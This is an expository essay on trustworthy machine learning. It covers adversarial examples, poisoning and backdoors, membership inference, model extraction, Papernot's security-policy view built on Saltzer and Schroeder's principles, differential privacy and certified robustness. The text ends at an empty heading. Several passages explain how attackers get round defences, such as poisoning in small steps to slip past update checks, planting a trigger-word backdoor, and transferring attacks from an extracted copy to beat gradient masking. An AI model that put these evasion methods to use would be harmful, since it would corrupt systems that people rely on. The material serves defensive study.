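# What it means for a machine learning system to be trustworthy

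## Learned models, their attackers and secure design

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. To build a spam filter, a programmer could write rules about suspicious words. With machine learning, the programmer instead collects thousands of messages that people have already sorted and runs a procedure that adjusts a mathematical function until it reproduces their sorting. That function is the model. People now use such models to analyze medical records and detect network intruders.

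Research on trustworthy machine learning studies when people can rely on a model, especially if someone has a reason to make it fail. Developers usually measure a model's average performance on data like the data it learned from, but an attacker looks for the case where the model does worst. Papernot (2018) described this mismatch in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, the written version of a keynote to a security workshop, and looked for help in an older field, the design of secure computer systems.

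### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Its developer starts with n examples, each of them an input x (a medical record, say) paired with a correct label y. A loss function puts a number on each mistake. The simplest one charges 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so that the average loss is just the share of mistakes. Training is a search for the function f with the smallest average loss over the training examples:

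$$R_S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{loss}(f(x_i), y_i)$$

This is usually called empirical risk minimisation. The computer searches in small steps, each time picking an example and working out how the loss on it would change if each of the model's internal numbers (its parameters) moved slightly. It then shifts them all in the direction that lowers the loss. This only works if the loss changes smoothly, which a count of mistakes does not, so developers train on a smooth substitute and count mistakes afterwards.

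Low loss on the training examples is of little use in itself, because the developer already has their labels. The model has to work on new data, so the method assumes that training examples and later inputs are independent draws from a single probability distribution. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of sampling eligible voters in the United States. An ideal sample would pick voters uniformly at random from the whole population, but some people don't answer, and populations change over time. Still, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes, the theory needs some assumption that links past and future data.

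People often confuse two measures of how well a model carries over to new data. *Generalisation error* is the model's error on new data from the same source as its training data. The *generalisation gap* is that error minus the error on the training data, so the two are equal only when the training error is zero. Suppose that half the patients in some population are ill. A model that always answers "healthy" gets 50% of both the training records and new records wrong, so its generalisation error is 50% and its gap is zero. A properly trained model might get 1% of the training records wrong and 6% of the new ones. Its gap is larger, at five percentage points, but it is clearly the better model. *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022) gives an untrained network as an example of a model with a small gap but a possibly very large error.

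Computing the generalisation error exactly would take an endless supply of fresh data, so developers estimate it on a test set, a batch of examples that they kept out of training. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, the chance that the error on n test examples is more than t below the true error is at most exp(−2nt²). With 10,000 test examples and a t of two percentage points, that bound is exp(−8), or about 1 in 3,000. A measured error of 6% is therefore solid evidence about future patients from the same population, but the inequality does not apply to inputs from anywhere else.

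### An input that does not belong

Papernot's example of an unexpected input involves a medical insurer whose model uses applicants' records to classify them as at high risk of cancer, at high risk of diabetes, or at low risk. A nearsighted applicant belongs to none of the groups that the developer had in mind, but the model will still assign one of these three classes.

The cause is the last step of the computation. A neural network classifier produces one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If the nearsighted patient scores 0.2 for cancer, 1.1 for diabetes and 3.0 for low risk, softmax gives probabilities of 5%, 12% and 83%. The three probabilities add up to 100% for every possible input, even a page of random numbers, so the classifier cannot assign any probability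 to "none of the above".

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, does not help. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class, so it reaches zero only when that probability is 100%. Papernot sees this as an implicit assumption that every training example is completely unambiguous. Every training example also has one of the three labels, so the training data include no case where the right response is to decline.

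"Low risk" may be a fair description of somebody whose only complaint is poor eyesight, but the model would have reached it by accident. The 83% reflects how the three scores compare with one another and does not show whether the training data had any bearing on this patient. Better training would not fix this because, as Papernot notes, the problem remains even for a model that has recovered the training distribution perfectly. Papernot used a variant of the example (diabetes, anorexia, healthy) at a US National Academies workshop. According to *Security Risks of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*, Papernot added there that a large part of the possible inputs probably lies outside anything the developer has modelled, and that the output for some of them would be random.

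### Average risk and worst-case risk

The nearsighted patient turns up by chance, whereas an attacker searches for trouble. To put the difference in symbols, write E for the average over new draws (x, y) from the source, δ for a change to the input, and r for the *perturbation radius*, the largest change that the attacker may make. Average risk is on the left and worst-case risk on the right:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{loss}(f(x), y)\big] \qquad\qquad R_r(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le r} \mathrm{loss}(f(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

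Average risk is the generalisation error. The worst-case version follows *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). For each input, the attacker picks the permitted change that raises the model's loss most, and the resulting losses are then averaged. For images, a common rule lets the attacker alter every pixel by at most r, with r small enough that people do not notice the change.

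If the loss counts mistakes, subtracting each risk from one gives an accuracy. *Standard accuracy* is the share of unmanipulated test inputs that a model gets right. *Robust accuracy* is the share it gets right however an attacker alters them within the stated limit.

An attacker can choose to leave the input unchanged, so worst-case risk can never be lower than average risk. We can infer little else about worst-case risk from the average. The model with a 6% error on new patients could have a worst-case error anywhere from 6% to 100%. The constant model's error stays at 50% because no change to the input changes its answer, so robustness to attack does not by itself make a model useful.

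A toy calculation shows how much more a deliberate change to the inputs can do than a random one of the same size. Suppose a model adds up 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and decides by the sign of the total. If every input moves by 0.02, up or down at random, the effects mostly cancel and the total typically shifts by about 0.06. If each input instead moves up by 0.02 where its weight is positive and down by 0.02 where it is negative, the effects all add, and the total shifts by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 2. When the original total is −1.5, almost no random change of this size would alter the decision, but the deliberate one raises the total to 0.5 and flips it.

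Attackers can find such directions using derivatives of the loss, which developers also use to train the model. Developers take the derivatives with respect to the model's parameters and adjust those to reduce the loss, whereas attackers take them with respect to the input and change it to increase the loss. Mądry and colleagues therefore treat robust training as two nested searches, an inner one for the most damaging change to the input and an outer one for the parameters that best withstand it.

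A worst-case risk near zero would give strong assurance, since it would cover every change within r, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. But the nearsighted patient's records might not lie within r of any record in the insurer's population, so a model could score perfectly on both formulas and still classify that patient at random.

### The main attacks

Altering an input is only one way to attack a model. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classify attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and means, and by whether the attack comes during training or after deployment. The attacks that matter most here are these:

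- An *adversarial example* is an input that somebody has altered slightly and on purpose so that the model errs. At the National Academies workshop the computer scientist Bo Li showed a stop sign with black and white rectangles stuck to it, which an object detector took for a "Speed Limit 45" sign.
- *Poisoning* is tampering with training so that the model misbehaves, for instance by slipping false records into the training data. A *backdoor* is misbehaviour that a chosen trigger sets off, so the attacker typically needs a hand in both the training data and the later inputs.
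- *Membership inference* means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. If the training data came from a cancer clinic, the answer alone gives away a diagnosis.
- *Model extraction* means sending a model chosen queries and using its answers to reconstruct it, or to train a close copy. The copy may be valuable in itself, and it also gives the attacker a private target to practise on.

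Practicing on a copy helps an attacker because different models tend to make the same mistakes. As Papernot explains, adversarial examples that work on the copy are likely to work on the original too. Security researchers call an attack *white-box* if the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its training, and *black-box* if the attacker can do little more than send queries. Extraction makes this distinction less clear, since it can turn query access into something close to full knowledge.

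The worst-case risk in the formula covers only adversarial examples. Poisoning changes the function f before anyone computes its risk. Membership inference and extraction don't require the model to make errors, so a model with perfect robust accuracy could still reveal whose records it was trained on. No single accuracy figure, standard or robust, can therefore measure security as a whole.

All of this applies beyond image classifiers. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first poisoning attacks targeted systems that generated signatures for computer worms, in 2006, and spam filters, in 2008. Their separate list of attacks on generative models, the kind behind chatbots, also includes backdoors and membership inference, and adds prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads.

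### Ten principles from 1975

Designers of ordinary computer systems had run into a similar difficulty decades earlier. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), wrote about machines shared by many people, some of whom might want to read or change the others' files. Testers had tried to break into a large number of general-purpose systems and had succeeded every time, and nobody had a complete method for building a large system without flaws. Saltzer and Schroeder attributed this to the negative nature of the requirement, which is to prevent *all* unauthorised actions. Normal use does not expose failures to meet it, because ordinary users do not attempt the actions that should be blocked, and a test set misses flaws in a learned model for much the same reason.

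For want of a method they offered principles from experience. Eight make up the main list:

- Economy of mechanism: keep the design small and simple, so that people can inspect all of it.
- Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless there is positive reason to permit it.
- Complete mediation: check every access to every object for authority.
- Open design: let security depend on secret keys or passwords, never on a secret mechanism.
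- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys and give them to different holders.
- Least privilege: give each program and each user only the powers that the job requires.
- Least common mechanism: minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on.
- Psychological acceptability: make protection so easy to use that people apply it correctly by habit.

They took two more from physical security and held that these apply only imperfectly to computers:

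- Work factor: compare the cost of defeating a mechanism with the attacker's resources.
- Compromise recording: keep a reliable record of any breach, which can sometimes replace a costlier barrier.

They had reasons for their doubts. The time needed to guess a password can be calculated. There are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords, which would take a person a long time to type in by hand, but a machine that tries a million a second can get through them all in less than half a second. But many intruders get in through a programming error, and nobody can say in advance how long it takes to find one. Records can also fail, because an intruder in a computer may be able to erase the traces, whereas a burglar who forces a flimsy filing cabinet leaves visible damage. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, reports that most analysts now accept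 both principles and that event logs are a standard part of secure systems. Smith also reports that simplicity, complete mediation and psychological acceptability have lost ground.

Fail-safe defaults have lasted better. Smith illustrates them with the back door of a shop, which stays locked from the street but can be opened from inside in an emergency. Saltzer and Schroeder, who credit the principle to E. Glaser in 1965, argue that it makes mistakes easier to notice. If a system lists who may enter and leaves out someone by mistake, that person complains and the staff correct the list. A mistaken omission from a list of who may *not* enter lets in someone who is unlikely to report it. The insurer's classifier has the opposite default, since it answers everyone.

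Saltzer and Schroeder meant the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that violates one deserves a careful review, which may find the violation harmless. Papernot proposed applying the principles to machine learning, which leads to one view of trustworthiness, built on a security policy with checks and safe defaults. Other researchers would rather have a mathematical proof about the model, a surrounding system that stays safe even if the model goes wrong, or evidence of dependable performance in use. These researchers and Papernot disagree about what must be true of a learned system before someone is entitled to rely on it.

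## The security view: policy, admission control and safe defaults

In *What Does It Mean for Machine Learning to Be Trustworthy?*, Papernot (2020) holds that a learned system should earn trust the way any secure computer system does. Its designers first write a *security policy*, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. They then look for evidence that the system complies, and they make it refuse when that evidence is missing. The policy has to come first because without one nobody can say which behaviour counts as a breach. Papernot therefore holds that secure design requires a solid understanding of what legitimate behaviour by a model looks like.

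### A policy in three parts

The informal policy that Papernot offered in 2018 is that the system should accurately model exactly the task it was designed to solve. This breaks down into three requirements:

- The implementation is correct. It has no numerical instabilities, for example, in which rounding errors grow until they spoil the result.
- The system solves the task, with correct predictions on all valid inputs.
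- The system solves *only* that task, so it contains no backdoor or other behaviour that an attacker has planted by poisoning the training data.

The third requirement is easy to overlook because a model can break it and still do well on every ordinary test. Suppose somebody tampered with the insurer's training records so that the model rates any application containing a certain misspelling as low risk. None of the test records contain the misspelling, so the test accuracy does not change. Whether the model's answer for the nearsighted applicant breaks the second requirement depends on whether such applicants count as valid inputs, which the policy does not specify.

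Papernot did not claim to have a formal version, and called stating these requirements precisely and unambiguously an open problem. Precision would not be enough, though. Papernot's 2019 slides give a "toy" policy for image classifiers that requires the model's answer to stay the same for every change within the perturbation radius r. This policy is exact, but if a change smaller than r turns a picture of one thing into a picture of another, a model that labels the first picture correctly must get the second wrong to comply. A model trained to satisfy the policy may learn to ignore differences that matter, which researchers call excessive invariance.

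### Before, during and after use

One stage of enforcing a policy is *model assurance*, which means gathering evidence, before the model is used, that it meets its policy. Ordinary testing gives only weak evidence. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) explain in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that finding n failures shows there are at least n, whereas a security engineer wants to know that there are at most n. Papernot therefore wanted to move from testing towards verification, but the usual tools need adapting. Many of them measure how many lines of a program have been run, and a neural network runs nearly all of its lines on every input.

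*Admission control* begins once the model is in use. The system runs the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that nothing leaves without permission, and a separate check examines the input and output together before releasing the answer. Papernot thought this necessary even for a model that has passed assurance. A program can comply with its policy and still contain a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets overlong input overwrite memory. Similarly, a model that complies with its policy might still fail under an attack that no one foresaw when writing the policy.

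In the last stage, auditing, the system records what happened, and an analyst or a program searches the records for violations. Papernot claimed only that the two later stages "may address lack of assurance".

The obvious design for admission control is a *reference monitor*, a component that checks every request against the policy and cannot be bypassed. When someone requests a file, an operating system's monitor checks their identity against a list of who may use it. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that checking every access requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Many learned models answer almost anyone, as search engines do, so the monitor has no list of permissions to consult, and blocking an account does little to stop an attacker who can open a new one for each batch of queries. Papernot concluded that the check has to focus on the query and its answer.

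Stricter logins would help only partly. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user, and a paying customer can copy a model as well as a stranger can. Knowing exactly who the nearsighted applicant is doesn't help in that case, because the problem is that the model's answer has no basis.

### Two fail-safe defaults

Papernot gave two examples of fail-safe defaults for learned models.

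The first is to withhold predictions that the model makes with low confidence. Suppose the insurer sets the minimum at 90%. The system runs the model on an applicant's records and releases the answer if the largest of the three softmax probabilities is at least 90%. Otherwise, it returns nothing or passes the file to a member of staff. The nearsighted applicant's highest probability was 83%, so the system would rightly withhold the answer.

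Papernot conceded that an attacker will probably adapt to the threshold. The attacker can change the input to make the model's scores larger. If the nearsighted applicant's scores double from 0.2, 1.1 and 3.0 to 0.4, 2.2 and 6.0, the probability of "low risk" rises from 83% to 97% and the system releases the answer, even though the applicant's health is no clearer than before.

The threshold still makes attacks harder. With three classes and no threshold, the system can output a wrong label whose probability is just over one third. With the threshold, that probability has to reach 90%, which generally takes a larger or more carefully chosen change to the input. Some attacks that used to work will therefore fail.

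Rejecting suspicious queries also turns away some honest users. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 queries are attacks, and the threshold stops 90 of them but also blocks 5% of the honest queries. The system then blocks 4,995 honest queries to stop 90 attacks. Papernot acknowledged this trade-off, and preferred checking whether the training data support a prediction, as Deep k-Nearest Neighbors does, to relying on the model's own confidence.

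The second example concerns a model that keeps learning after release, such as a spam filter that updates itself as users report messages. Any batch of reports could contain poison, so the system does not apply updates automatically:

1. It computes a candidate model from the current model and the new batch.
2. It measures both models on a held-out set of examples.
3. If performance has changed little, the candidate replaces the current model. Otherwise the system discards the candidate along with the batch.

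Suppose the filter classifies 95% of held-out messages correctly and the check tolerates a change of one percentage point. A poisoned batch that would cut accuracy to 87% fails the check. But the system compares each candidate with the current model, not the original one, so an attacker could get ten batches through that each lower accuracy by 0.8 points and together bring it down to the same 87%. In Papernot's account, the defence still forces the attacker to introduce the changes gradually, which takes more effort. The filter's owner also gets ten chances to notice the decline.

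This check does much less against backdoors. A batch can train the filter to let through any message with a certain odd phrase without affecting accuracy on held-out messages, if none of them contain the phrase. The check therefore helps enforce "solves the task" but does little to enforce "solves only the task". Papernot's 2019 slides describe it more narrowly, as a way to mitigate poisoning that makes the data drift.

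Fail-safe defaults were appealing in 1975 partly because people who are wrongly refused complain, which brings mistakes to light. This also applies to the confidence threshold, since an applicant who gets no answer will want to know why. It applies less to discarded updates, because nobody is likely to complain that the filter ignored a batch of honest reports. An overcautious filter could therefore stop learning without anyone noticing.

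### What the other principles add

Open design is the principle with the most evidence behind it. A secret model may not stay secret: an insider can leak it, anyone who owns a device that runs it may be able to take the software apart, and attackers can extract a copy through queries. Hiding only the derivatives that attackers use to find adversarial examples does not work well either. Some training methods produce *gradient masking*, where the model's derivatives no longer point towards damaging changes to an input. An attacker can get around this by computing the changes on an unmasked model and trying them on the defended one. In a measurement that Papernot reproduced, examples made this way raised the defended model's loss more than examples made on the defended model itself.

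By the work factor principle, it makes little sense to design CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep out bots) that defeat every model when attackers can pay people a small amount to solve them. Papernot added that how difficult an attack is depends on who has to commit first. A model's owner may train it to give an odd response to a secret trigger, to recognise stolen copies by querying them. This is called watermarking, and the watermark is technically a backdoor. The owner has to commit to it before the thief tries to remove it. In 2018 Papernot judged such behaviour easier to remove than to insert robustly, which gives the thief the advantage. The defender has the advantage against a hostile backdoor, because the attacker has to commit first.

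Complete mediation applies to both queries and data. The operator needs to control access to the model and its predictions, and to know where the training and test data came from. If nobody can verify the data's origin, poisoned data can enter the system no matter how carefully it checks queries.

Least privilege suggests that whoever runs a model for other people need not see their data. With homomorphic encryption, a company could compute a prediction from a patient's encrypted records without being able to read the records or the prediction. Papernot also imagined a system that loses access to its training data after training. This would remove one way to get the data, but membership inference would still be possible because it needs only the model's behaviour.

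Compromise recording requires deciding what to log. The insurer could record each query that matches, or nearly matches, a training record. A burst of such queries would suggest that somebody is trying to work out whose records the model learned from. Papernot expected auditing to be important wherever logins are weak, but described the design of auditing systems as largely an open problem. For instance, it was unclear how to distinguish the queries of someone copying a model from ordinary use. In his January 2020 talk, Papernot proposed tracing predictions back to the training data that influenced them, which would help identify poisoned records, adversarial examples and queries that might leak private information.

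### The example of cryptography

Most of these measures make attacks harder but don't rule them out, so attackers and defenders keep responding to each other. In *Research summary*, Wright (2020) retells a comparison from one of Papernot's talks, in which a householder locks the door against intruders, then the windows in case of a bear, and then the chimney in case of a hawk. Papernot asked whether machine learning could be secured more systematically, and looked to cryptography for a model.

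According to Papernot, cryptography made much of its progress after researchers formally defined the *security game*, which specifies what the attacker can do and what counts as winning. In a standard game for encryption, the attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them and has to say which it is. The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than a coin toss. Such a definition limits the attacker's resources but not their methods, so it covers methods that nobody has invented yet. Papernot gives the example of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, whose version 1.3 benefited from formal analysis and provable guarantees.

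Because much of a learned model is also mathematics, Papernot asked whether security goals might be easier to state formally for machine learning than for ordinary computer systems, but left the question unanswered. One obstacle is the lack of precise bounds connecting a model's performance in training to its performance in use.

*Differential privacy* is already a suitable definition of privacy. It guarantees that including any one record changes the probability of any outcome of training by at most a set factor, e^ε. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so an outcome that has a 10% chance without a patient's record has at most about an 11% chance with it. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows. It is also a property of the training algorithm, so nobody has to define a valid patient record.

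Papernot also argued, drawing on differential privacy, that researchers should frame security and privacy goals to align with generalisation. Intuitively, a model that depends little on any single record has to rely on patterns that many records share, and those patterns also help with new data. In support, Papernot cited PATE, a private training method in which a single change improved both privacy and accuracy.

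The case for robustness was less developed. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) had argued that accuracy and robustness do not conflict in principle, since nobody can manipulate a classifier that is right on every possible input. But for imperfect classifiers, it proved a lower bound on expected loss that rises with the chance of an attack. Suppose an attacker is present with probability q and can shift the inputs so that even the best model of a given type has a loss α higher than the best loss without an attacker. Then every model of that type has an expected loss of at least the best attack-free loss plus qα. For example, if the best attack-free error is 6%, the chance of an attack is 10% and α is 20 percentage points, the expected error is at least 8%. A richer type of model can do better but needs more data, and in practice the amount of data is often fixed.

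Papernot called the existence of a systematic approach to security a conjecture. The need for a policy is better established, because assurance, admission control and auditing all involve comparing behaviour with one. It is much less certain that security will get a definition as useful as differential privacy. Papernot left open whether such a definition should concern the training data or only the algorithm, and whether it should cover attacks during training as well as attacks in use. The definition would also have to work outside image recognition, so it could not rely on limits on pixel changes. A later talk at the machine learning conference ICML, *What does it mean for ML to be trustworthy?*, kept the same three research directions: verification and admission control, records of compromise, and formal frameworks that align security with learning.

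### Permissions and valid inputs

The analogy with access control is weakest in the policy itself. Permissions are discrete, and somebody writes them. If a file's owner lists Alice as a reader, Alice may read it, and an error in the list is just a failure to record what the owner wanted. Nobody has a comparable list of the valid inputs to a medical model, let alone the right answers. Papernot noted that people use machine learning partly to find out which inputs are valid. For images, a programmer can easily state which values each pixel may take, but most combinations of those values look like static, and no one knows how to write a rule that picks out natural photographs.

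Admission control therefore risks becoming circular. A check that recognised every valid input and every correct answer would already do the model's job, so the insurer would not need the model. Any weaker check will make mistakes, and attackers can search for them. Saltzer and Schroeder mentioned a simpler case, rules that depend on the content of the data, such as one that allows access only to salaries under $15,000. They left such rules to other researchers, even though this one only requires comparing two numbers.

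One reply is that conventional security has similar difficulties. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) acknowledges that a defender may be unable to tell whether a model is receiving unfamiliar input or is under attack, but notes that engineers already deal with subtle, irregular bugs in large programs that are hard to interpret. The comparison holds for finding faults, but machine learning models still lack a specification. An engineer who discovers that a login page accepts wrong passwords knows at once that this is a fault, whereas an odd prediction may be an error or a correct answer to an unusual case.

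A better reply is that a fail-safe default requires a positive reason to permit, not a complete list, and the designer can make that requirement as strict as the task demands. The insurer could answer only applicants whose records closely resemble those of many past patients with the same known outcome, and refer everyone else to a doctor. This check does not have to solve the whole task, so it avoids the circularity. It would send many valid applicants to a doctor too, but gaps in the designer's knowledge would then cause delay and expense instead of arbitrary answers. The reply works only if resemblance can be measured in a way that attackers cannot exploit, and that has to be tested by experiment.

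*SoK* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Papernot's group, treats the question of who should write the policy as something to settle among several parties. The owner of a model makes claims about its risks, users decide whether to trust the claims, and a regulator audits them. The survey describes these interactions as a Stackelberg game, in which one party moves first and the others respond. It also adds two concerns to the earlier framework: proof of who owns a model, so that somebody answers for its failures, and ways to patch or retire a model after release. The survey assumes that society has already defined the norms, so the insurer cannot use it to decide which applicants count as valid.

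The policy is even harder to write for general-purpose language models, because "solves only the task" assumes the model has a specific task. *Position* (2025) argues that these models are not designed for a single well-defined task that defenders could secure, and that the resulting problems are harder to define than older ones involving small changes to images.

When such models work as agents, though, an owner can permit or forbid each action, such as opening a file or sending a message, so some of the conditions of 1975 return. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principles on this basis. Its design allows an action only if every applicable layer of control explicitly approves it, and it treats the audit record as a basic component rather than a fallback.

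Somebody still has to decide what the agent may do. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) suggests that administrators could write the rules, or software could infer them from the user's request. It adds that such fine-grained rules do not suit some agents, especially those that operate a whole computer, browser or phone. If a learned model infers the rules, an attacker who can mislead that model can change the policy.

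## The formal view: trust what has been proved

A confidence threshold stops the attacks that its designer has tried, and perhaps some others. Before they trust a model, researchers who take the formal view want a mathematical proof that it keeps a stated property against every attacker in a defined class. The class might be everyone who can change each pixel of an image by up to r, or everyone who has a copy of the finished model and wants to know whether it was trained on a certain patient's record. As in cryptography, the proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

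Testing cannot give the same assurance, because there are too many possible inputs to test. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 brightness values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. An attacker who can raise or lower each value by up to two can choose from as many as $5^{3072}$ variants, a number with more than 2,000 digits.

Defences without proofs also have a poor record. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine of them from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on some form of gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. On privacy, Papernot similarly points out that testers can measure how far a model has memorised the text of particular training records, but that a low score does not show that it has memorised none.

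### Differential privacy

The most mature guarantee of this kind concerns privacy. Let M be a training algorithm that makes some random choices, and let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in a single record. M is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

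An outcome is the finished model or anything someone later infers from it. If ε is 2, the factor e^ε is about 7.39, so an outcome with a probability of 1% when a patient's record is absent has a probability of at most about 7.4%, plus δ, when the record is present. The formula also holds with the two data sets swapped, so the record cannot make an outcome much less likely either.

ε limits what an attacker can learn. If we ignore δ, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a patient's record is in the training data can be at most 88% sure after studying the model when ε is 2, and at most 52.5% sure when ε is 0.1. A guarantee with a large ε is still a theorem, but it provides little protection. The guarantee also applies to each record separately. If a patient has five records in the data, the factor for all five is e^(5ε), which is about 22,000 when ε is 2.

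Within those limits the guarantee is unusually strong. Abadi, Erlingsson and colleagues (2017), in *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems*, assume an attacker who can inspect the model's internals. The guarantee therefore holds however many queries the attacker sends, and the owner need not keep the model secret.

The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, a variant of the step-by-step training described earlier. It depends on the gradient, the list of derivatives that shows how to adjust the parameters to lower the loss. Each round goes as follows:

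1. The computer picks a random batch of training examples and works out a separate gradient for each one.
2. It clips every gradient to a maximum length C. If C is 1, a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, shrinks to (0.6, 0.8).
3. It averages the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and moves the parameters by a multiple of the result.
4. An accounting procedure adds the privacy cost of the round to a running total.

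Papernot's slides compare this with ordinary training, which has no clipping and no noise. Both changes are necessary. Clipping ensures that any one patient can shift the sum of the gradients by at most C, so noise of about that size blurs the difference between a batch with the patient and a batch without. If the gradients were not clipped, one very unusual patient could change the parameters by an arbitrarily large amount, and no fixed amount of noise would hide the change. The noise usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

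The accounting matters because training takes thousands of rounds. If each of 10,000 rounds has an ε of 0.01, simple addition gives a total of 100, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. The moments accountant, which Abadi and others introduced with DP-SGD in 2016, tracks how the random noise in different rounds combines. Its total grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so it can give a far smaller provable ε for the same training run.

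In 2017 Abadi and colleagues compared the method with Saltzer and Schroeder's principles and found that it did not fit all of them well. They likened changing the central loop of training to open-heart surgery, which conflicts with the principle of economy of mechanism. They also noted that δ can be read as the probability of a failure in which privacy is lost but accuracy is not. A fail-safe design would instead preserve privacy and produce a useless model when something went wrong.

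An algorithm that publishes each record it receives with a probability of one in a million, and otherwise ignores the data, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001. Yet given a million records, it will publish one on average. Developers therefore choose a δ well below one divided by the number of records. Abadi and colleagues add that nobody had considered how to detect or report such failures, so compromise recording doesn't help. They leave open how serious the problem is, since the fault may lie in the theory and not in the algorithms. For DP-SGD, a fault in the theory is more plausible, because DP-SGD adds noise and never publishes a record outright, and δ mostly covers rare draws of the noise in which the privacy loss is somewhat above ε.

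### Pushing intervals through a network

For adversarial examples, the aim is to prove that no change to the input within r alters the model's answer. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces each input value with the range the attacker could give it and computes the resulting range at every later stage of the model.

The earlier toy model adds up 1,000 inputs with weights of +0.1 or −0.1 and decides by the sign of the total. If each input can move up or down by 0.02, the total can move by 2, so a total of −1.5 becomes a range from −3.5 to 0.5. That range includes positive numbers, so the method certifies nothing. If each input can move by only 0.01, the range is −2.5 to −0.5. Every total in that range is negative, which proves that no permitted change flips the decision.

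A neural network repeats this kind of sum in many layers. Between layers, it usually applies a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. Applying ReLU to both ends of a range gives the new range. At the last layer, the method compares the lowest possible score of the predicted class with the highest possible score of each other class. If the predicted class's score is still higher, the method certifies the prediction for every input within r.

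Intervals are imprecise because they ignore how quantities depend on one another. Suppose two neurons (the network's units of computation) both pass on the same input x, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero. But if x lies between −1 and 1, the method subtracts one range from the other and gets a range from −2 to 2. Such errors grow from layer to layer, and the method then fails to certify inputs that no attacker could exploit.

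Developers can deal with this during training. Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, made the computed bounds part of the loss, so the network learned parameters that keep the ranges narrow. Adversarial training instead uses whatever damaging inputs an attack happens to find. Developers can also use a more precise verifier. It can bound each neuron by straight-line functions of the input instead of two fixed numbers, which lets the two copies of x cancel. It can also split a hard case into parts, a technique called branch and bound. Splitting x into the ranges from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 1 narrows the result to between −1 and 1, even with plain intervals, and further splits narrow it more. However, the number of parts can double with each split, which increases computing time.

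### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the version that most researchers now use. To classify an image, the system makes many copies, adds fresh random noise to each one, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the top class comes up with probability at least p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B, the answer cannot change within a radius of

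$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal draw falls with probability p. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, and r is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

This works because the noise hides small changes. The noisy copies of an image and of a slightly altered version are mostly the same pictures, so a class that wins 90% of the votes for one cannot lose the vote for the other. The formula gives the exact distance at which it might lose, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If each brightness value runs from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a distance of 0.64 could alter all 3,072 values of a small image by about 3 levels out of 255, or a single value by 163 levels.

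The method works for a model of any size, but the guarantee applies to the whole voting procedure, not to the model alone. It is also statistical, because the system can only estimate p_A from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, then p_A is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which certifies a radius of about 1.2 when σ is 0.5. A unanimous vote from 100,000 copies raises the radius only to about 1.9. *RRISE* (2026) describes a shortcut in which a second model estimates the radius in one step, with certified accuracy close to that of the full procedure. This saves a great deal of computing, but someone has to bound the second model's errors before its estimate counts as a guarantee.

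Researchers summarise such results as *certified accuracy*. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026), which applies smoothing to a newer type of network, measures it as the share of inputs that the model labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a chosen r. Certified accuracy can never exceed robust accuracy, and it can be lower because a model may resist attacks on an input without anyone being able to prove it. Certified accuracy falls as r grows. In *CEAR* (2026), a comparison of methods that combine several models, more noise slowed this decline but reduced performance in regions where the models were highly confident.

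### What verifiers can handle

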